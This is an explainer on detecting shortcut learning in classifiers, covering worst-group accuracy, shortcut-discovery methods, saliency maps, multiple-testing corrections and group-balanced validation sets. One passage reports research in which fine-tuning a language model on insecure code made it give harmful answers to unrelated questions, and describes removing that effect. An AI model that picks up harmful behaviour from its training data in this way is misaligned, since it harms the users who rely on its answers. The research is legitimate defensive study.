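# Detecting shortcut learning with small balanced held-out sets when labels and target data are missing

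## What shortcut learning is and why ordinary validation misses it

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph or a medical scan, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers collect examples whose class they already know, called the training data, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model until its predictions agree with those classes. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over the training examples. It doesn't otherwise control which features the model uses, so the model can use any feature that lowers this error.

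A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but need not predict it in use. A *core feature* determines the class wherever people intend the classifier to work. Shortcut learning occurs when a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut, wholly or in part. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped together failures that researchers had studied separately under names such as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but took its cues from the questioners' faces. Many later papers use "spurious correlations" and "spurious features" to mean much the same thing.

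To illustrate the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when position no longer went with shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules score well on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so a high score doesn't show which rule the network learned.

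### Birds and backgrounds

The most common test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The core feature is the bird itself, and the background is a shortcut because most waterbirds in the training data appear on water and most landbirds on land.

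An *attribute* is the recorded value of a suspected shortcut, here a land or water background. A *group* contains all examples that share a class and an attribute value, so the Waterbirds dataset has four groups. A group is *aligned* if its attribute points to the right class, as with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The other two groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are *conflicting* because their backgrounds point to the wrong class. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

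Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with the same birds. For somebody who wanted to classify by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be the distraction. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise only from how the data was gathered. Real waterbirds do spend more time near water, so a larger sample of the world will contain that correlation too. A correlation would come from data gathering if, for instance, one photographer supplied all the waterbird pictures and signed every one.

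Surveys disagree on how to define a spurious correlation, and the difference matters for testing. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that the attribute occur with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts* objects that a correlation can be spurious even when it is perfect. The broader definition is safer here because it includes perfect correlations. Under a perfect correlation, the conflicting groups are empty in both the training data and any held-out data from the same source, so a test on such data cannot expose the shortcut.

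The same problem occurs in real medical data. Doctors may treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect collapsed lungs and tested it on sets of 300 scans with the condition and 300 without it. None of the scans without the condition showed a drain. The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier gives a random positive scan a higher score than a random negative one, where 0.5 amounts to guessing. The AUC was 0.85 when every positive scan had a drain, 0.81 when half did, and 0.77 when none did. The classifier therefore did worst on patients without the treatment, who probably need a detector most. An AUC of 0.77 is still far from guessing, which suggests that the classifier also used evidence from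 the lungs. Patients with drains may also differ from the others in other visible ways, such as the size of the collapse, so the comparison alone cannot show that the tube accounts for the whole difference.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The training objective averages the error over all examples without taking the attribute into account. Ye and colleagues explain that training will favour the attribute if it usually goes with the class and is easier to learn than the class. A rule based on the attribute then misclassifies the examples in which the usual pairing doesn't hold.

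Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, simulated what happens to examples where the shortcut conflicts with the class. Their data had one core feature, one shortcut that agreed with the class in 90% of cases and varied on a larger scale, and many columns of pure noise. A linear classifier with ordinary training relied on the shortcut for the majority and fitted the conflicting examples through the noise columns, in effect memorising them. Memorised examples count as correct during training, but memorising them does not help the classifier with new examples of the same kind.

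Real networks show a similar pattern. In one experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training on Waterbirds reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every group, including waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% on the test images in the worst group. Training accuracy therefore does not reveal the shortcut, even when broken down by group.

### What the average conceals

Training accuracy overstates how well a model performs on new data, so developers hold some data back. An *ordinary validation set* is held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. It generally exposes memorisation, but it has the same small share of conflicting examples, so its average accuracy mostly reflects the aligned groups. *Worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy over all groups, is not weighted by group size.

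*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports both average and worst-group accuracy for ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on general photographs, after ordinary training on Waterbirds. The researchers kept the settings with the best average validation accuracy. Over three runs, average accuracy was 97.7% and worst-group accuracy was 44.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between the two classes. The standard Waterbirds test set is balanced across groups, so they computed the average by reweighting its images to match the training mix, in which about 5% of images are conflicting. The 97.7% therefore estimates the accuracy a developer would see on ordinary held-out data.

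Those figures date from 2024, and newer results show a similar pattern. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 97.3% average and 62.6% worst-group accuracy for ordinary training. *SAGE* (2026) reports a narrower gap, with 90.8% average and 73.2% worst-group accuracy. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), which fits only a linear classifier on fixed features from a small pretrained network, accuracy is 97.3% for landbirds on land and 56.5% for waterbirds on land. Averages from different papers may not be directly comparable, because even for the same classifier, an average that weights all groups equally will be lower than one that weights them by their share of the training data.

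Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how large the fault is. When Sagawa and colleagues repeated ordinary training with a much stronger penalty on large weights, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. When they instead stopped training early, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Across the three runs, average accuracy varied by 3.5 points and worst-group accuracy by more than 53 points.

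Low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a classifier learned a shortcut from its training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 74.5% average and 51.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for an unmodified vision-language model, a general image-and-text model that was not trained on this dataset. Such a model may have learned to associate birds with backgrounds in its earlier training, or one group may be harder to classify. Comparing the aligned and conflicting groups within one class gives better evidence of a shortcut, because the class stays the same while the attribute changes.

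### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has the following accuracies. The numbers are invented, and the birds are only a reminder of what each group stands for.

| Group | Kind | Accuracy | Share of ordinary validation set | Share of group-balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, attribute 1 (waterbird on water) | aligned | 98% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Class 1, attribute 0 (waterbird on land) | conflicting | 60% | 2.5% | 25% |
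| Class 0, attribute 1 (landbird on water) | conflicting | 70% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Class 0, attribute 0 (landbird on land) | aligned | 99% | 47.5% | 25% |

The two aligned groups average 98.5% and the two conflicting groups 65%. If a share *s* of the data is aligned, and the two groups of each kind are equally common, the overall accuracy is

*s* × 98.5% + (1 − *s*) × 65%.

Overall accuracy is 96.8% when 95% of the data is aligned and 81.75% when the groups are equal in size, even though the classifier and its accuracy within each group are the same.

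A rule that used only the background would be right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one, so it would score 95% on the ordinary set. The first classifier's 96.8% is less than two points better. A second classifier with 96% accuracy in all four groups would score 96.0% on the ordinary set and look slightly worse than the first, but on a set with equal groups it would score more than 14 points higher. Biased validation data can therefore also lead to the wrong choice between models.

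The ordinary set contains evidence of the fault. Among 1,000 examples, the first classifier would make about 32 errors, more than half of them on the 50 conflicting examples. The average does not show this concentration. To see it, someone has to know which examples are conflicting, and even then each conflicting group would have only 25 examples.

The ordinary set in the table hides the fault even though it is a *class-balanced set*, with 50% of its examples in each class. A *group-balanced set* has equal numbers in every group. This makes attribute and class independent, so knowing the background gives no information about the bird. People can build such a set by selecting, collecting or editing examples.

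The invented accuracies are close to some real ones. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports accuracies of 97.6%, 70.5%, 77.0% and 98.2% for the four Waterbirds groups, measured on 1,000 test images. When everything except the apparent background was blanked out, the accuracies fell to 90.6%, 30.3%, 34.5% and 97.3%. The model classified the first and last groups almost as well without the bird, but misclassified about two-thirds of the images in the other two. The masks were built from image segments the model selected, so they separated bird from background only approximately.

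### Class labels, group labels and target samples

The worked example assumes that every image has a recorded class and background. In practice, any of three things may be missing.

A *class label* is the true class of an example. A *group label* is the class together with the attribute value. The attribute value can be available when the class is not, and it is often easier to obtain. In the study by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, two data science students with no medical imaging experience marked the chest drains. *Target samples* are examples from the *target distribution*, the data that the classifier will meet in use. A developer has no target samples if the hospitals buying its classifier have not yet shared any scans, even if the developer's own data has class and group labels.

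Papers that claim to work "without labels" differ in which labels they omit. The whitening method of Holstege and colleagues rescales the features so that none dominates through its variance. It needs no "auxiliary labels", meaning labels for the shortcut, but the classifier still trains on class labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods into those with group labels for training, those with group labels for validation only, and "unsupervised" ones. Ordinary training counts as unsupervised here, although it requires the class of every training example. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid "privileged information", meaning group labels in training and validation, but use group labels to score the final test. "Unsupervised" has another meaning in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), which treats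 waterbirds on land as the target. In domain adaptation, the word conventionally means that the method has target examples but not their class labels. Such a method usually learns the classes from labelled data elsewhere.

Two measurements do not require class labels. The *prediction gap* is the difference in the rate of positive (class 1) predictions between the two attribute values. The *flip rate* is the share of inputs whose prediction changes when only the suspected shortcut changes. The table shows what a held-out set allows in each case.

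| Class labels | Attribute values | Possible without target samples | What unlabelled target samples would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Available | Accuracy in each group, worst-group accuracy, and the average for any assumed mix of groups | How often each attribute value occurs in use, once somebody records it |
| Available | Missing | Average accuracy, accuracy per class, and a search for patterns among the errors | A check on whether inputs in use resemble the held-out ones |
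| Missing | Available | Prediction gap, and flip rate if somebody can edit the feature; no direct measurement of accuracy | The rate of positive predictions in use |
| Missing | Missing | Flip rate if somebody can edit the feature; estimates of accuracy that depend on assumptions | The same estimates for the inputs that matter |

A developer can know that a set is balanced without having its group labels, for example when the person who assembled it guarantees equal groups but passes on only the class labels. In the worked example, the developer would still see accuracy drop from 96.8% to 81.75%, with 79% in class 1 and 84.5% in class 0, but could not tell from those figures that the errors in class 1 fall mainly on waterbirds on land.

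## Finding features the classifier may be using as shortcuts

A group-balanced set is balanced only for the attributes its builder chose. A set balanced over land and water backgrounds may not reveal that a classifier relies on a photographer's watermark. The builder therefore first needs a list of features the classifier may be using as shortcuts.

Statistics can show that a feature predicts the class in the training data, and experiments can show that the classifier relies on it, but neither can show whether the feature will still predict the class after deployment. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) points out that no method can in general identify shortcuts from training data alone, because two causal models can produce the same data but differ in which feature is stable. Identifying shortcuts therefore requires outside knowledge.

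### Domain knowledge and provenance

The easiest way to identify possible shortcuts is often to read an account of how the data were produced. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) cites pneumonia models that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals. Neither feature is part of the condition being diagnosed, and someone who knew how the hospitals made the images could have suspected both before training began.

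A developer can ask which sites, devices and dates supplied each class, whether staff had treated or marked patients before taking the image, and whether different people labelled or processed the different classes. Specialists can also recognise irrelevant details that a developer would overlook. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes a study in which radiologists judged whether a lung classifier was focusing on image borders, arrows or the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray.

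If the records contain a suspected feature, a developer can tabulate it against the class. A common summary is the *odds ratio*, the odds of the class when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. In the earlier worked example, 1,000 ordinary validation images would include 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds on water, and 25 waterbirds and 475 landbirds on land. The odds of a waterbird are 19 to 1 on water and 1 to 19 on land, so the odds ratio is 361. Much weaker links can still matter, and a strong link doesn't prove that the classifier uses the feature.

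### Starting from the classifier's errors

Records cover only what somebody thought to write down. *Slice discovery* instead looks for subsets of the data, called slices, on which the classifier does badly. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of method, which find slices using errors and class labels, recorded metadata, or clusters in the network's internal representation. All of them return examples without explaining why the classifier fails on them. The images in a slice of misclassified waterbirds might share a land background, but they might also share poor light or an unusual species. Achara and colleagues note that a slice may not reveal whether the classifier's failures come from one shortcut, several shortcuts, or a lack of evidence for the right class.

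ShortcutProbe goes a step further and tries to extract what the errors have in common. It works on *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs just before its last layer. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each class, say waterbird, collect held-out examples that the network correctly predicts as waterbirds, and examples of other classes that it wrongly predicts as waterbirds.
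2. Learn a small number *K* of directions in the embedding space. The last layer must still predict "waterbird" for both collections when it receives only the part of each embedding that lies along these directions.
3. Retrain the last layer so that this part of the embedding no longer supports correct predictions.

If the *K* directions are the columns of a matrix *A*, the method keeps *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v* from an embedding *v*. This is the closest point to *v* that combinations of those directions can form, and a penalty keeps it near *v* so that it stays relevant to the input. The reasoning is that a landbird on water and a waterbird on water have different classes, so if the network makes the same prediction for both, the water may be the cause.

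The method needs class labels to separate right predictions from wrong ones. It also needs held-out data. When Zheng and colleagues used training images from Waterbirds instead, worst-group accuracy barely improved, because the network already classified most of those images correctly. With half of the validation set, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds. It rose from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which gender is a shortcut for predicting blond hair, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays.

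These figures show that the repair worked, but that is only indirect evidence that the method found the shortcuts. In the paper's own control experiment, retraining also helped when the directions were random, which weakens that evidence further. The procedure returns *K* directions for any classifier, even one without a shortcut, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The directions also have no names, so a developer who wants to build a balanced set would still have to inspect the examples that score highly along each one and guess what they share. Alavi ran ShortcutProbe independently and found large gains on Waterbirds, CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of car images with two shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy did not improve on either version of Spawrious, a set of dog images with misleading backgrounds. It stayed at 55.1% on one and fell from 34.1% to 32.7% on the other.

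Alavi automates this guess in the mistake-driven version of PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). For each class, the method compares two sets of examples. The "trouble set" contains held-out examples that the classifier gets wrong or gets right only narrowly, and the "history" contains the training examples that it classifies correctly by the widest margin. A vision–language model writes captions for both sets, and a second model scores how strongly each image shows the concepts in the captions. The method keeps concepts whose frequency differs between the sets by more than random reshuffling would explain. A language model then merges these into hypotheses such as "water background" and drops those that describe the object itself. Finally, the method edits the suspected feature and tests whether the classifier's scores change more than they do under edits that should not matter.

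Identifying the classifier's mistakes requires class labels. The version without labels instead fills the trouble set with examples on which the classifier has low confidence, and examples on which two networks that differ only in their training seed disagree. In nine runs on the three datasets with exact edits, it confirmed the same edits as the labelled version. However, if both networks have learned the same strong shortcut, they may agree on the wrong answer with high confidence. The trouble set would then exclude these examples, which are the most informative ones.

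With labels, the confirmed hypotheses identified the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars, gender on CelebA, and the background on the easier version of Spawrious. On a variant of Waterbirds with an added watermark, the method identified both the background and the watermark, but in one run it found the watermark only after retraining had removed reliance on the background. One strong shortcut can therefore hide another, so a first list of suspected shortcuts may be incomplete.

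On the three datasets with exact edits, the language model only chose among edits that Alavi already knew to be relevant, such as swapping the background or toggling the watermark. This tests whether the method can pick the right feature from a short list, which is easier than finding an unknown one. The scoring of the names also depended on their wording. Under keyword rules that Alavi fixed in advance, the first run counted as a success on four of five datasets by the lenient rule and on two of five by the strict one, mostly because the strict rule rejected plurals.

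PEEL is unusual in reporting a direct check for false alarms. The first version of its test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, as shortcuts. This happened because the trouble set and the history consist of examples with extreme scores, which almost any large edit shifts. When Alavi compared each edit with a placebo of the same kind instead of with minor pixel changes, the count fell to 0 of 30 and the genuine confirmations stayed the same. But Alavi chose this comparison after seeing the problem. Even if the 30 checks were independent, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10% at the 95% confidence level. One CelebA run that used edits from an image generator also kept a hypothesis that Alavi calls irrelevant.

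### Starting from patterns in the training text

In text, a program can check many suspected features exactly, such as whether a sentence contains "never" or has fewer than eight words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses such checks to search for shortcuts without first collecting errors. Its main test case is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), although a sentence containing it can have any of the three relations to another sentence.

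The search begins with 5,000 training examples, balanced by class. A language model reads them in small batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short expression that is true or false for any text, and a second model checks that the expression matches its description. The program then merges duplicate patterns and splits the examples into a discovery set and a validation set. On the discovery set, it tests every pattern against every class with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a link at least as strong would arise by chance. It corrects for the number of tests and repeats those that are still significant on the validation set. It also drops patterns that occur in nearly all examples of a class, since they may be part of the class's definition.

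This procedure finds patterns in the data that correlate with a class. To test whether the classifier uses a pattern, the program first checks the classifier's predictions on examples that contain the pattern but belong to a different class. If the classifier predicts the associated class unusually often on these examples, a language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. The pattern counts as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowers the predicted probability of the associated class by more than a fixed minimum and the drop is statistically significant.

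On MNLI, the statistical stage selected ten patterns. They included three forms of word overlap between the sentences, which correlated with implication, and negation in the hypothesis, which correlated with contradiction. Earlier researchers had documented both. The editing stage confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT, a widely used language network, and six for its successor RoBERTa. The pattern that failed on both networks had an odds ratio of 10.01, more than three times that of "never". The strength of a correlation is thus a poor guide to whether a classifier depends on the pattern, and suspected shortcuts for one network may not apply to another trained on the same data.

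To check for false alarms, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to two sets of film reviews, which the classifier had to label positive or negative. The statistical stage again selected ten patterns for each set, mostly sentiment words. Thirteen of the twenty occurred often enough for the editing test, which confirmed none of them as shortcuts. This is correct, since sentiment words are real evidence for the class. But the edits had to preserve the review's meaning, so a positive review would stay positive after losing one positive word. The result shows only that the classifier does not depend on any single word, and it comes from one network and one random seed.

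CivilComments, a set of online comments that the classifier has to sort into toxic and non-toxic, is a harder case for the method. The search recovered terms for six of the eight identity groups recorded in the dataset, missing "male" and "female", and the editing stage confirmed that the classifier relies on all ten selected patterns. One of the ten was derogatory language. A classifier that predicts toxicity from derogatory language is arguably working as intended, so this pattern may be a false alarm. No statistical test can catch this kind of false alarm, because only a person who knows what "toxic" should mean can decide whether the reliance is a fault.

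When several patterns occurred in one text, the rewriting removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. In a manual check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the original class. Because every pattern must be a true-or-false expression about the text, the search cannot find shortcuts based on topic or style. By contrast, when Alavi applied the mistake-driven search to MNLI, it confirmed only features of style and missed the overlap and negation patterns.

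### Gradients and weight changes

A developer may also be able to detect a shortcut from the trained network itself, without collecting errors or proposing patterns. *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues, 2025) tests this on measurements taken over time, such as heart recordings or motion sensor readings. The method uses the *gradient* of the loss, which measures how much the training error would change if one input value changed slightly. For each class, it averages the gradient at every time point over all training examples and takes the absolute value. The score is the largest of these values divided by their sum. A score near 1 means that a single time point accounts for nearly all of the sum.

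The researchers added a spike at the first time point of every positive training example in 40 public datasets and left the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. The spike clearly harmed 24 of the 40 networks, and in 19 of those 24 the score for the affected class exceeded the alarm threshold of 0.15. The score did not exceed the threshold for any of the 24 networks trained on the original data, but in four of the spiked datasets it also exceeded the threshold for the class without the spike.

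The absence of false alarms depends on the threshold, and Ibarra and colleagues do not describe using separate data to choose it. The highest score on an original dataset was 0.146, just below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.10, their published scores would give 22 detections out of 24 and two false alarms. The score also depends on the length of the series, because with *m* time points it cannot fall below 1/*m*. This minimum is about 0.04 for the shortest series in the study, which produced the 0.146 score, and about 0.001 for the longest. The planted spikes were also easy to detect because they appeared at the same place in every positive example. A cue whose position varied would spread its gradient over many time points and might never produce a peak.

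Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for traces of shortcuts in the network's weights instead. Fine-tuning adapts an existing network to a new task. LoRA, a common way to do this, adds a low-rank matrix of changes to each of several weight matrices. The method decomposes each matrix of changes into pairs of input and output directions and treats the strongest pair as the shortcut.

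The reasoning depends on three assumptions. The shortcut must push the weights in the same direction in every training example, the real task must spread over many directions, and the push from the shortcut must be much stronger than the average push from the task. Under these assumptions, the researchers prove that the match between the strongest pair and the true shortcut, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

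1 − 2*m* / (*a*√*r*) − a term that shrinks as the data grow,

where *m* is the strength of the task's average push, *a* the strength of the shortcut's, and *r* the number of directions over which the task spreads. If the shortcut is ten times as strong as the task and the task spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.96 in a large dataset. If they are equally strong and the task spreads over only four, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

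The experiments used text-generating language models rather than classifiers. In one, fine-tuning on insecure computer code made a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with the strongest pair blocked, the share of such answers fell from 4.0% to zero, not counting incoherent ones. In another, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial advice raised the rate of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, and blocking reduced it to 39.7%. As with ShortcutProbe, successful repair is indirect evidence that the method found the shortcut. Every matrix of changes has a strongest pair, even when there is no shortcut, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report no test on a network without a shortcut. They advise inspecting the directions and using domain knowledge to judge them. The assumption that the task spreads widely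 may also not hold for a classifier with two classes and a simple task. The strongest pair could then be the core feature.

### Saliency maps

The most familiar tool for inspecting an image classifier is the *saliency map*, a heat map that marks the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. Saliency maps have exposed some well-known shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves, but the viewer in such demonstrations often knows what to look for.

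Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to a single class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They then compared networks shown to rely on the added signal with networks shown not to. For the tag, they measured how closely each saliency map resembled an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Across four map methods and three tasks, scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag, and from 0.41 to 0.81 for networks that ignored it on the same kind of image. A bright spot on a tag is therefore weak evidence that the classifier uses it. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew about it.

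The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who did not know about the planted signal gave the faulty classifier a median of 3 when they saw saliency maps and 4 when they saw only its predictions. The maps made them more doubtful but did not lead them to reject it. Among participants who knew about the signal, the median with saliency maps was still 3. It fell to 2 only for those who saw a concept test, which measures how strongly predictions depend on a feature that the user defines with example images. The user must therefore already suspect a particular feature to run the test.

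In a reply the same year, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that saliency maps contain more information than people can see. Using simple images of shapes, they trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained another classifier to tell from a saliency map which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut, compared with 50% for guessing. On images from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

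The two studies are compatible. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the maps of faulty and sound networks differed on images without the tag, but a viewer could not tell from the difference that a tag was the cause. The method of Cardozo and colleagues can't directly identify the cause either, because it needs many networks known to have the shortcut, and a developer who can train those already suspects a particular feature.

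Grouping similar saliency maps can make recurring patterns easier for a person to notice, and Achara and colleagues develop this idea. They compare the tested classifier's map with those of two other networks, one trained to predict the suspected attribute and one trained for the original task on roughly balanced data. They count regions that the classifier shares with the attribute network as evidence of a shortcut, after allowing for the balanced network. This can show where in the image a shortcut lies and which images it affects, but only for an attribute that somebody has already named and labelled. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using saliency maps in general to check a specific suspicion, on images that contain the suspected signal and for the class that signal suggests.

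### False discoveries and fresh data

All these methods can produce many suspects, and testing many suspects produces false alarms by chance alone. A test at the 5% level flags a harmless feature 5% of the time. If a developer tests 20 harmless features and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An automatic search produces more false alarms because it runs many tests. Checking 100 text patterns against three classes takes 300 tests, and about 15 of them would flag a pattern even if no pattern were linked to any class.

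The usual remedy is a stricter limit for each test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the feature is harmless. With 20 suspects, the *Holm* correction, which PEEL uses, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, accepting suspects until a p-value exceeds its limit. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which UNMASK uses, compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/20 and accepts every suspect up to the last one that meets its limit. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted suspects at or below 5%, at least when the tests are independent. The table shows both corrections applied to invented results in which the other 16 p-values are all above 0.05.

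| Rank of suspect | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |

Without a correction, all four suspects would pass. Three pass under Benjamini–Hochberg and one passes under Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg, the looser correction, suits a search for suspects because a later test can still rule out a harmless feature, while a feature dropped at this stage may never be tested again. Holm suits the final test better, since a false alarm there could lead to needless retraining.

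Fresh data are still needed after a correction, because selecting the largest effect also exaggerates its size. Suppose each of 20 attributes divides 200 held-out images into two halves, and the classifier predicts the positive class half the time regardless of the attribute. For each attribute, the gap in positive prediction rates between the halves has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the attributes are independent, the largest of the 20 gaps will exceed 15 points about half the time. A developer who picked that attribute and reported its gap from the same images would wrongly report that the classifier relies on it substantially, when the gap would average zero on new images.

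Testing a suspected shortcut on fresh data of the same kind protects only against chance correlations. UNMASK takes its discovery and validation parts from the same dataset, so a correlation that arose from the way people wrote the sentences will appear in both. Separating the suspected feature from the class requires a set in which somebody has deliberately broken the correlation. That balanced set is small and expensive, so the search should use only the training data and the ordinary validation set. Similarly, Alavi states that PEEL's certificate, a bound on the classifier's error under the tested edits, is valid only for data that the search never used. A short list of suspects also makes confirmation easier. With three suspects fixed in advance, the strictest Holm limit is 0.017 instead of 0.0025, so a smaller set can detect the same effect.

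## Building a balanced set and deciding its size

After making a short list of suspected shortcuts, a developer builds a held-out set in which none of them predicts the class. The developer must decide how to break the correlation between the shortcuts and the class, and how many examples to put in each group. If there are too few examples, the test can miss a faulty classifier or flag a sound one.

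### Why equal classes are not enough

Balancing the classes needs only class labels but, as in the earlier worked example, leaves the shortcut intact. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists the group sizes for MNLI, the set of sentence pairs. Each class has almost exactly a third of the training examples, yet 76% of the pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, compared with 30% of the other pairs. A classifier can therefore gain from using negation words even though the classes are balanced.

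On Waterbirds, balancing the classes can even strengthen part of the shortcut. The training set has 1,113 waterbirds and 3,682 landbirds, and waterbirds make up 85% of the images with a water background. Suppose a developer randomly discards landbirds until 1,113 remain. Only about 56 of these would be on water, so waterbirds would then make up 95% of the images with a water background. The table compares this with group balance. (The counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, whose table appears to swap the names of the two birds. The names here follow the original description of the dataset.)

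| Set | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training images | 1,057 | 56 | 184 | 3,498 | 95% |
| Class-balanced | 1,057 | 56 | 56 | 1,057 | 95% |
| Group-balanced | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 | 50% |

A balanced set breaks the shortcut by making class and attribute independent, so that P(*y*, *a*) = P(*y*)P(*a*) for every group, where *y* is the class and *a* is the attribute value. Equal groups are the simplest case, but classes can differ in size as long as each has the same mix of attribute values. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds validation and test sets this way by splitting each kind of bird equally between land and water backgrounds. Plain average accuracy on such a set still gives more weight to the larger class. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*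 (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by averaging the group accuracies with equal weight, which requires group labels.

### Quotas and subsampling

The most direct way to balance the groups is to collect examples until each group reaches a set quota. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026) tested their classifiers on 100 images from each of four groups, both for Waterbirds and for ISIC, a collection of skin images in which coloured bandages appear on 50% of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones.

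Quotas for rare groups are hard to fill. If one in 200 images of malignant tumours shows a bandage, finding 100 of them means looking through about 20,000 images. Another clinic may have more images with bandages, but it is safer to draw every group from the same mix of sources. The other clinic may also use a different camera, and the new set would then replace one shortcut with another.

If the developer already has a large labelled dataset, holding back more of it can fill the quotas. The public version of MNLI sets aside about 5% of its examples for development and another 5% for a test set with private labels. To measure accuracy in the rare groups, Sagawa and colleagues pooled the usable examples and re-split them into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The smallest group had 1,521 training examples, which implies about 600 in the validation set.

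*Subsampling* keeps the smallest group in an existing set whole and randomly discards examples from the others until all groups are equal in size. It is simple but wasteful. It would keep 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images.

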